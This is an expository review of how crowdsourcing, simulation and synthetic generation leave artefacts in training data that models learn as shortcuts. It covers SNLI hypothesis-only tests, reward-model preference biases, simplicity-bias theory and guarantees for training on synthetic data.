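# Artefacts in crowdsourced and simulated training data, and how models learn them in place of the task

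## What construction artefacts are and how data acquires them

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, messages marked as spam or not, or pairs of answers marked with the one a reader preferred. For many tasks, no such examples are readily available, so researchers create them. They may pay people over the internet to write or judge text, which produces crowdsourced data. They may also use a renderer, a physics engine, a language model or a person playing a role, which produces simulated data (called "synthetic" when a machine generates it). Crowdsourced and simulated data differ from deployment data, the inputs a model receives once it is in use, in ways that researchers seldom intended.

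A construction artefact is a regularity that enters a dataset through the way people or machines made it, and that predicts the label (the right answer attached to an example) there but not reliably in use. A model trained on the data may learn a shortcut: a decision rule that relies on the regularity and fails where the regularity is absent. The artefact belongs to the data and the shortcut to the model, and one can exist without the other. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes the separation formal. An attribute $a$ counts as a data artefact for the label $y$ if, in the training data,

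$$P_{tr}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{tr}(Y=y),$$

and the trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that pass. Taken alone the inequality is too generous, because it lets in every honest clue. The word "delicious" predicts a favourable restaurant review, and goes on predicting it after deployment. An artefact has to meet a second condition, that the association changes outside the dataset: $P_{tr}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{use}(Y=y \mid A=a)$.

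### From an instruction to a habit

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) shows how such a regularity gets into data. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open a second, the hypothesis. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the SNLI hypotheses (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each caption had its own box, which fixed its label, so workers wrote sentences to fit labels they had been given. When the task arises in use, both sentences already exist and someone wants to know how they relate.

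The instructions included sample answers. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

Suppose a worker gets a caption about a man playing the guitar on a beach, with many more captions to come. The quickest way to write a true sentence is to drop detail and say that a person is outdoors. For a sentence that might be true, the worker can add a motive that the caption doesn't settle, such as that the man is playing to impress his friends. For a false sentence, the worker can say that he is asleep. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found these habits throughout the corpus. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment,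 purpose clauses and adjectives with the neutral label, and "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction. Cats also appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. These patterns are strong enough that a classifier which never sees the premise labels about two thirds of the test hypotheses correctly.

Gururangan and colleagues attribute this to haste and to the sample answers, but they inferred both causes from the finished text without watching anybody write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, have better evidence on the sample answers. For each of 14 language benchmarks, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions and searched for it in the data that workers produced. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the sample questions and 60.5% of the collected examples. For two of the benchmarks, they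 also compared questions that workers wrote with and without seeing samples, and the pattern was much rarer without them.

A pattern of this kind can narrow what a model learns even when it is not an artefact in the strict sense. A question that begins "How long", for example, does not give away its own answer. On DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions about texts, a model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on further questions of that form and 31.8 on the rest. Training on the full set, which adds a minority of differently worded questions, closed the gap.

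### Other ways of making data

Workers who only rate answers also leave traces in the data. Developers use their comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer and is then used to train another model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. Annotators had picked the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The preference for lists may be mostly genuine taste, because people also liked them in a controlled comparison that changed little except the format. Jargon is a clearer case of an artefact, because the reward models favoured it far more than people did in the controlled comparison.

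Comparisons don't include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured whether raters reward answers that validate the user's claims. They often did in two well-known datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but often marked such answers down in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. If most users in a dataset are right, answers that agree with them are usually right too, and the dataset contains too few mistaken users to tell whether raters rewarded correctness or agreement.

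A renderer draws a scene from a description, so every label is free and exact, but the images also share the renderer's own textures and lighting. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a January 2026 review by Pathak, Gupta and Jain, lists robot navigation among the affected tasks, where models rely on the simulator's floor texture and lighting and then fail in the real world. Rendered scenes also leave out whatever nobody thought to model, which most affects rare cases such as a wet floor or a toppled chair.

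Prompting a language model for labelled text is cheaper than hiring workers, but the text still contains artefacts, and haste can't explain them. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave language models essentially the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. In Mistral 7b's text, 99% of the occurrences of "There" were in entailments, and the sample entailment in the prompt begins with that word. GPT-4 produced "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentence pairs, mostly as a stock way to contradict a caption.

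Generated text also leaves out the mess of real writing. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that its model-written requests, in the voices of five types of user, contain too few typing errors, fragments and switches between languages. It adds that this matters less in the many deployed systems that tidy a query before searching. The differences between real and generated queries mattered more in *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), which compared searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Real searches averaged seven words and often just named a topic, while generated ones averaged ten to twenty. Over 90% of the generated searches needed a language model's help before the system could find sources, compared with 27.8% of the real ones.

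Questions that a model writes from documents also leave out unanswerable ones, because each question's answer is in its source document by definition. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), nearly half of the authentic queries called for live information or a refusal.

Researchers can also ask a person or a model to play a part, such as a customer or an attacker, and the instructions then show in the data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructed one simulated user to make typing errors in roughly one word in five and another to be impatient from the start, whereas a real person would become frustrated because something went wrong.

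A dataset assembled from existing material can also contain artefacts if its positive examples come from one source and its negative examples from another. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular corpus for fake-news detection in which all 21,417 genuine articles come from a single newswire, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and the house style still separates the classes when the name is deleted. Some marks of origin are largely imperceptible to people, such as the traces of JPEG compression that *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies as shortcuts in large general-purpose image collections.

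Assembling classes separately also loses their true frequencies, since the maker decides how many examples of each to include. In a benchmark of drone inspections of power lines, 37.9% of the examples are defective, while *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) puts reported rates on real lines one to two orders of magnitude lower. Class frequencies affect what share of a detector's alarms are correct. For example, one spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) wrongly flags 0.82% of legitimate messages. If it also caught every spam message, 99% of its alarms would be correct on a test set that is half spam. That share would drop to 93% if one message in ten were spam, and to 55% if one in a hundred were.

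### Why a held-out test passes the artefact

The standard check on a trained model is a held-out test, in which researchers set aside part of the dataset, usually at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part it has not seen. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split leaves the artefact about equally common in both parts. In the benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues studied, the instruction patterns covered on average 59% of the training examples and 62% of the test examples. A rule that exploits an artefact is therefore right about as often in one part as in the other. A larger test set built the same way would only give a more precise measure of how well the rule does on such data.

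In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three are perfectly accurate on held-out pictures with the same layout, so the score is the same whichever one the network has learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

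Moving the shapes is a simple transfer test, which is a test on data collected or made differently from the training data. Verma ran a harsher one on classifiers trained on the fake-news corpus. Their held-out F1 was at least 0.98 even after Verma removed the agency's name (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect). On LIAR, a separately built set of short political claims, their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

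A low transfer score does not by itself show that a model learned an artefact. Short claims differ from news articles in length and subject, and some of the drop must come from those differences. In a milder test, Verma trained on some topics and tested on others from the same corpus, and F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Restoring the original proportion of fake articles raised it to 0.9427, so changed class frequencies accounted for most of the loss. A high transfer score does not always rule out an artefact either, because two datasets built the same way can share artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses alone did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own.

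Textbooks and lectures often illustrate the point with a story about tanks that probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network does well on held-out photographs but fails on new ones, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings and finds none in print before about 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in an article. The story is already called a "legend" in that article, as quoted in *Detecting Tanks*. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, which pictures were sunny and how the mistake was discovered.

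The tank story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, at a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, he had suggested from the audience that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one is known to have shown that he was right, and the tank research that best fits his memory used a processing step that removes overall brightness.

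*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* goes on to argue that the story exaggerates the danger, since modern image models train on varied pictures and the training procedure often alters their brightness at random. That is a fair point about brightness, but similar failures have been documented. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

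### Wrong labels, duplicates and social patterns

The most common dataset fault that people confuse with artefacts is the wrong label. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) traces wrong labels to annotators' mistakes, overlapping class definitions, missing expertise and clumsy merging of data. When Bowman and colleagues had four further workers label each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs, the majority upheld the original label in 91.2% of cases and overruled it in 6.8%. Artefacts can occur even when the labels are correct. For example, "The man is sleeping" is correctly labelled as contradicting a caption in which a man inspects a uniform. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artefacts come from a sample that leans towards certain kinds of example, and do not make any particular example incorrect. Relabelling therefore does not remove them, except where annotators all make the same mistake about the same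 kind of input, since a model can learn a consistent error as a regularity.

Leakage occurs when the same examples appear in both the training and the test part. Bowman and colleagues prevented it by keeping each caption in one part only. The workers' habits still appeared in both parts, because the same pool of workers had followed the same instructions throughout. In the fake-news corpus, a careless split leaves 19.37% of the test articles word for word in the training set. Verma deleted the duplicates, the agency's name and a topic field that revealed the label, and F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The score stayed high mostly because of style, which removing duplicates does not change.

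Some patterns in data are unwelcome even though they reflect the world accurately. Geirhos and colleagues mention a system that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. If the employers in its data did favour men, the pattern will keep predicting what such employers decide, and a transfer test at another firm with the same bias would find nothing wrong. Repeating the pattern is objectionable whether or not it predicts well. Proebsting and Poliak therefore measured artefacts and stereotypes separately, looking for words associated with a label in the first case and with men, women or other social groups in the second. In both the human-written and the machine-written text, terms for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity. The two categories can overlap when the people making the dataset supply the stereotype themselves. A worker who has to invent a detail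 about a woman in an unseen photograph may use a cliché, and if that cliché is mostly written in the "might be true" box, it is also a construction artefact.

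## Theory: why a model learns the artefact, and when made data is enough

A model can learn a construction artefact even when nothing goes wrong in its training. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and each example contains two clues. The first is a cue introduced when the dataset was made. It agrees with the label in 90% of the dataset but in only 50% of deployment data, which is no better than chance. The second is a real feature of the task, which agrees with the label 80% of the time in both. The clues are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, the cue is right equally often whether or not the feature is right.

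The most accurate classifier for this dataset weighs each clue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\text{cue: } \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20,\qquad \text{feature: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39.$$

The weights matter only when the cue and the feature disagree, which happens in 26% of the dataset. The cue is right in 69% of those disagreements, so the classifier always follows it. It scores 90% on a held-out test and 50% in use. A classifier that followed the feature would score 80% on both, so choosing between the two by held-out score would select the one that does worse in use.

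If the cue agreed with the label in only 75% of the dataset, its log-odds would be ln 3, about 1.10. The best classifier would then follow the feature and score 80% both on the dataset and in use. The cue would still distort its confidence. Based on the dataset, its confidence should be 92% when the feature and cue agree and 57% when they disagree, but in use it would be right 80% of the time in either case. If a system sent its least confident cases to a person, those cases would be no harder than the rest.

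Adding real evidence can also reduce the cue's influence. Suppose the cue is back at 90%, and the examples contain another independent feature that is right 80% of the time. The two features have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outweigh the cue when both oppose it, so the cue affects the prediction only when the two features disagree. The classifier scores 92.8% on the held-out test and 80% in use, where the two features could do no better without the cue.

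### Why networks favour easy cues

The arithmetic assumes a learner that extracts every cue and weighs it correctly. Neural networks often rely on a cue more than such a learner would. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to settle on simple patterns even when more complex ones predict the label as well or better.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard networks trained on the stacked images reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, although one of them scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs. Replacing the photographs at random did not change the networks' answers, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy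 to chance.

Networks also preferred a simple clue to complex ones that were more reliable. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs. They combined a one-piece clue that could classify 95% of examples correctly with several six-piece clues, each of which could classify every example correctly. Networks trained on the complex clues alone scored 100%, but when the simple clue was present, they ignored the others and scored about 95%. The shortcut lowered accuracy even on the held-out test, but nobody would have noticed without already knowing that 100% was possible.

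In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data in which they controlled both, and counted a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only where it exceeded that of the statistically optimal classifier. In one set-up, the real feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. Networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. In a version with pictures, a standard image network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

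In Hermann and colleagues' derivation, the output of a simplified network with one hidden layer responds more to whichever of two features has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's size in the input and $\mu$ its predictive strength. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a $\mu$ of 0.84. The output therefore responds more to the less predictive feature once that feature is about one and a half times as large as the other. The derivation rests on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not how strong it is.

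The same analysis finds no such bias in linear networks, but a linear model can still learn a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained one on 1,000 examples, each containing a feature that determines the label completely, a cue ten times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random noise values. The model classified every training example correctly. When the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time in testing, the model scored under 40%, while using the feature alone would have scored 100%.

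Puli and colleagues trace this to how standard training behaves when some linear rule fits all the examples. It approaches the solution that classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. A weight of 0.1 on the enlarged cue gives as much margin as a weight of 1 on the feature, so using the cue keeps the weights smaller. The cue is wrong on about a tenth of the examples, and the model gets those right by memorising their noise. Hermann and colleagues analysed a learner that trains on the whole distribution and so has no noise to memorise, which is probably part of why the two results differ. Natural language inference is closer to Puli's case than to the opening example, because the premise and hypothesis together usually determine the label. Cleaner labels would not necessarily stop a model from learning the cue.

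How often a cue agrees with the label affects how much a model relies on it, separately from how easy the cue is to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) tested this by making two copies of each image in a set, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. Repeating some of the matching copies made the cue agree with the label more often without adding any new pictures. Networks trained on this set relied on the cue more than networks trained on the balanced one.

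Whether more data helps depends on how the cue compares with the feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to state, plus $D$ bits per example for whatever it fails to predict. With few examples the cost of stating the rule dominates, so a simple cue is the better bargain. The learner switches to the feature at

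$$N^{*}=\frac{L_{\text{feature}}-L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}}-D_{\text{feature}}}$$

examples. In the opening example, a cue that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty per label, and the feature leaves 0.722. If the feature took 1,000 more bits to state, the switch would come at about 11,200 examples, and below that number the learner would use the cue even though it predicts less well. A cue that is right 90% of the time leaves only 0.469 bits, so no amount of data would bring about the switch.

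More data can also introduce a shortcut. Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, adding a simple cue (coloured ink) in some runs and a complicated one (a set of small watermarks) in others. As the training set grew, networks moved from colour to the digit's shape in the colour runs, and from shape to the watermarks in the watermark runs, because the watermarks predicted the label better but took many examples to memorise. Across settings, the switching points predicted by the theory correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses only one cue, but the networks shifted gradually and mixed cues along the way.

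Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical paper, lists several definitions, including the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, the number of straight pieces in the boundary, and the feature's position and size in an image. Without an independent measure of simplicity, the explanation risks becoming circular, because a feature may be called easy just because networks learned it. Hermann and colleagues come close to this with Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds tend to appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. They infer that the background is more available because networks over-rely on it. They then test the idea by shrinking the background or removing its colour, and the networks get better at recognising birds whose background points to the wrong label.

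If a cue is easy for a model to learn, that may also make it easier to find. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that early in training, a network's outputs separate the examples that contain such a cue from the rest. If the cue has little enough noise, it almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

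### Whether a single word should predict the label

In these experiments, the researchers already knew which clue was the artefact. Ordinary text contains thousands of candidate words, and many predict the label for good reasons. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule that in a language-understanding task, no single word should give any information about the label. Their example is "amazing" in a film review. The word usually accompanies praise, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how to understand their reviews.

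Gardner and colleagues also model how people break the rule while making data. A writer thinks of an example from a perfectly balanced language. If it pairs the word with the less expected of two labels, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. The share of the word's appearances that carry the expected label is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

which is one half with no discarding and two thirds when $r$ is one half. The number of examples does not appear in the formula. Collecting more from the same process leaves the imbalance where it was and only makes it easier to detect. More writers help if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if all of them follow the same sample answers.

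To detect an imbalance, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions. If a word appears $n$ times, a share $p$ of those appearances carry a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any association, then

$$z=\frac{p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three balanced labels, so $p_0$ is one third. For a word that appears 400 times, 40% of them with one label, the numerator is 0.067, the denominator is 0.0236, and $z$ is about 2.8. For a single word, this is strong evidence, since chance would produce a value this large about once in 430 words. But Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words, and at that rate about 65 would reach 2.8 by chance. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to nearly 5. To pass with the same 40% share, the example word would need to appear about 1,230 times.

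The test picks out many common words with only slight imbalances, and models learn those too. For each SNLI label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to a trained model. The high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points relative to the low-scoring ones. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points for the one label tested. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a lone word is a strange input, and the model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

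The main objection is that words can predict labels even if nobody introduced a bias. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with invented restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose half the reviews are favourable, and nine in ten are phrased plainly while the rest use negation ("wasn't disappointing"). Then 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are favourable. Reviewers would have to negate half of their sentences to make the adjectives uninformative, and a richer language would need more of these exact balances to hold at once.

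Eisenstein suggests asking instead what happens to the label when the word changes. If reviewers in the dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a favourable review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's label, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is likely to fail on other data, and recognising this takes knowledge of the task as well as word counts. This test doesn't identify every shortcut. Adding "not" also changes the label, yet a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction has learned a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features, which the label partly depends on, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones like "pizza".

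*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that balancing fails even where it is attainable. In its toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner's rule. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would remove that cue, but balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Balancing also removes useful defaults. Someone who asks who the president is without naming a year usually means the current one, and a model could not learn that from a dataset in which every name was equally likely.

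Gardner and colleagues accept part of this. They say that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews, but object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. For a model that people will use, the $z$ test can only identify possible artefacts. A high value shows that a word predicts the label in the dataset, but the word is a construction artefact only if that association also changes in use, which the test does not measure.

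### When data made another way is enough

A developer who trains on made data wants some assurance about deployment. General theory offers bounds on how far the error can rise. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known one in 2010:

$$\text{error in use}\;\le\;\text{error on the dataset}+d+\lambda.$$

Here $d$ is the largest change between dataset and deployment in how often two candidate classifiers disagree, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of dataset error and deployment error that any single candidate achieves. In the opening example, one candidate follows the cue and the other follows the feature. They disagree on 26% of the dataset and 50% of deployment data, so $d$ is 0.24. The feature is wrong 20% of the time in each, so $\lambda$ is 0.40. For the classifier that follows the cue, the bound is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.40, or 74% error, while its true error is 50%. The bound is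 correct but too loose to be much use, and calculating $\lambda$ requires labelled deployment data, which the developer lacks.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) assumes that any given input has the same probability of each label in real and synthetic data, and that only the mix of inputs differs. Under this assumption, what a developer can guarantee depends on how well the synthetic inputs cover the real ones.

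In the favourable case, every kind of input that occurs in reality also occurs in the synthetic data, and the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is in reality, has an upper limit. Suppose that 20% of real driving scenes are at night but only 2% of simulated ones, and that the scenes are otherwise alike. The ratio is at most 10, so each point of avoidable error on synthetic data can become at most ten points on real data. Odunlami and colleagues show that the usual guarantee for training on real data then carries over:

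$$\text{excess error on real data}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\varepsilon+r_n}.$$

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen family of models falls short of the true label rule, and $r_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of synthetic examples grows. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant that increases with the density ratio. If the ratio has no upper limit but large values are rare enough, the error still falls, though more slowly. In a small trial, the real points formed a ring and the synthetic ones filled a disc that covered it. Training on either kind of data reduced the error at a similar pace, but the results from small synthetic sets varied much more because few of their points landed on the ring.

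Suppose that 5% of real scenes contain a wet floor and the simulator never renders one. Two models can behave identically on every synthetic scene even if one is right about all wet floors and the other is wrong about all of them. The models cannot be distinguished using synthetic data, however much there is, so no guarantee based on that data can exclude these errors, which could add up to five percentage points to the real error rate. If the synthetic data cover none of the real inputs, a model with a perfect synthetic score could be wrong on every real example.

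A small, consistent difference between made and real data is enough for coverage to fail completely. Some image generators turn a short list of random numbers into a picture, so their outputs take up no volume in the space of all possible images, just as a line drawn on paper covers none of its area. Most real images will fall outside what such a generator can produce. It is less clear whether this applies to newer generators such as diffusion models, and Odunlami and colleagues conclude that developers can hardly ever verify coverage in practice.

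This is also why closeness to the real data can't make up for a lack of coverage. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If every synthetic image were a real one with the brightness of the same pixel changed by one imperceptible step, from an even value to an odd one, the distance would be tiny, but the two sets would share no image. A sufficiently flexible classifier could use that pixel to answer correctly on every synthetic image, where the value is odd, and wrongly on every real one, where it is even.

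Such a classifier has to reverse its answer over a minute distance, and a smoothness condition forbids that. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Odunlami and colleagues impose such a limit on the model's score $f$, whose sign gives the answer, and on the true log-odds of the label, $f^{*}$. Around each synthetic point $x$ that the model classifies as the best classifier would, they draw a ball of radius

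$$r(x)=\min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^{*}(x)|}{L^{*}}\right).$$

If the score at a point is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within 1.5 units, so the model's answer stays the same within that distance. The other term similarly gives a distance within which the correct answer stays the same. Inside the ball, the model remains as good as the best classifier, so its excess error on real data is at most the chance that a real example falls outside all the balls. The guarantee holds even if no real input appears in the synthetic data.

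Under similar conditions the Wasserstein distance becomes informative again, because a second bound contains it multiplied by a smoothness constant. Stricter smoothness can increase $\varepsilon$, since a model whose output can only change slowly with its input may be unable to fit the true rule. A developer also can't calculate the radii from synthetic data alone, because they depend on the true log-odds.

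### A classifier built to fail

Odunlami and colleagues tested the worst case on realistic images. They took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators produced 32,200 new pictures from the descriptions. A separate network learned to tell real from generated pictures almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. The network may have used something as trivial as a trace of image compression, but any consistent difference is enough for the theory.

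They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. It had 99.25% error on real images but only 0.5% on generated ones, so anyone choosing between models by their synthetic scores would have rated it highly.

The researchers produced this failure on purpose, and needed real images to do so. For comparison, they trained 90 networks of widely varying designs in the ordinary way, on synthetic images only. Networks with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For the generator where the two errors were most closely related, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. Even with such a strong correlation, the two errors could still differ in size. The networks also ranged from basic to much more capable designs, so the correlation may be a poorer guide to choosing among several good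 ones.

The worst case shows that a synthetic score cannot by itself prove that a model works on real data, however large the synthetic set. It doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Odunlami and colleagues think that a network like theirs would almost certainly never arise in a normal run, and they attribute the good behaviour of the 90 networks to the built-in biases of neural networks. Simplicity bias is a plausible candidate. A rule that treats real and generated images oppositely is more complicated than one that recognises cats and bears, so the same bias that leads networks to shortcuts may also keep them from this failure. A few dozen labelled photographs would have exposed the reversed classifier. Detecting a smaller loss in accuracy takes more examples. With 400 real examples and a true error of 10%, the measured error would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage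 points.

Even ordinary runs can vary widely when coverage is poor. In a simpler trial, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved a disc of synthetic points away from the real ones. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error rose to the level of guessing. At one intermediate position, the best runs were still as accurate as possible while the worst did no better than guessing. When they moved the disc along the boundary, so that both classes remained, the typical run did much better than guessing even once the disc no longer overlapped the real points.

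### When the label rule differs

The opening example falls outside all these guarantees because the label rule differs between the dataset and use. Its coverage is excellent, since every combination of cue and feature occurs in the dataset and none is twice as common in use as it is there. But when the cue and the feature disagree, the cue is right 69% of the time in the dataset and 20% of the time in use. Assuming a shared rule is reasonable when the whole input determines the label, as a clear photograph of a bear does. The assumption fails when the input is ambiguous and the process that made the data settled the label in a way that doesn't hold in use.

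Training on made data can also fail when a model supplies the labels. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with correctly labelled examples and then retrains in rounds on a growing pool. In each round, the previous model labels a fixed share of the new examples and the true rule labels the rest, but the learner can't tell which labels came from the model. The usual method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the pool. Amin and colleagues prove that the error of the chosen rule can stop improving once models supply more than half of the labels, even when the task is only to find a cut-off point on a line. Wherever the previous model is wrong, most of the new labels then repeat its mistake. A held-out test from the same round would contain the same mistakes, so it would favour the old model over a corrected one. Amin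 and colleagues also construct algorithms that approach the true rule whatever the share of model-made labels, though they don't consider how much computation these algorithms need.

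## Tests that hide part of the input

A partial-input test takes little effort and can find some artefacts. A held-out score does not reveal them, and reading examples one at a time rarely does, because the regularities only show up across many examples. To run the test, the researcher picks a part of each example that should not be enough to determine the label, deletes the rest from the training and test sets, trains a new classifier on what remains, and scores it on the test set. For natural language inference, the classifier is trained on the hypothesis without the premise, and for a multiple-choice benchmark, on the answers without the question.

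The baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent label. If the classifier does clearly better, the remaining part of the input predicts the label in this dataset. Like the $z$ test for single words, this result does not show whether the association changes when a model is in use.

### The hypothesis without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues ran the test on SNLI with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus whose hypotheses workers wrote in a similar way but from more varied premises, such as fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%. On a second MultiNLI test set, drawn from genres absent from the training data, it scored 52.3% against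 35.2%. The cues were almost as useful in unfamiliar genres, presumably because the writing task was the same. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label in the training data:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

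The value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Rare words can distort the ranking. A word that occurs ten times, by luck always in contradictions, gets ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value with three balanced labels. A word that occurs 3,000 times, with 2,000 in contradictions and the rest evenly split, gets only 0.69, though it is a far more useful clue. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count first. The rare word's counts become 110, 100 and 100, and its value falls to 0.06, while the common word's falls only to 0.65.

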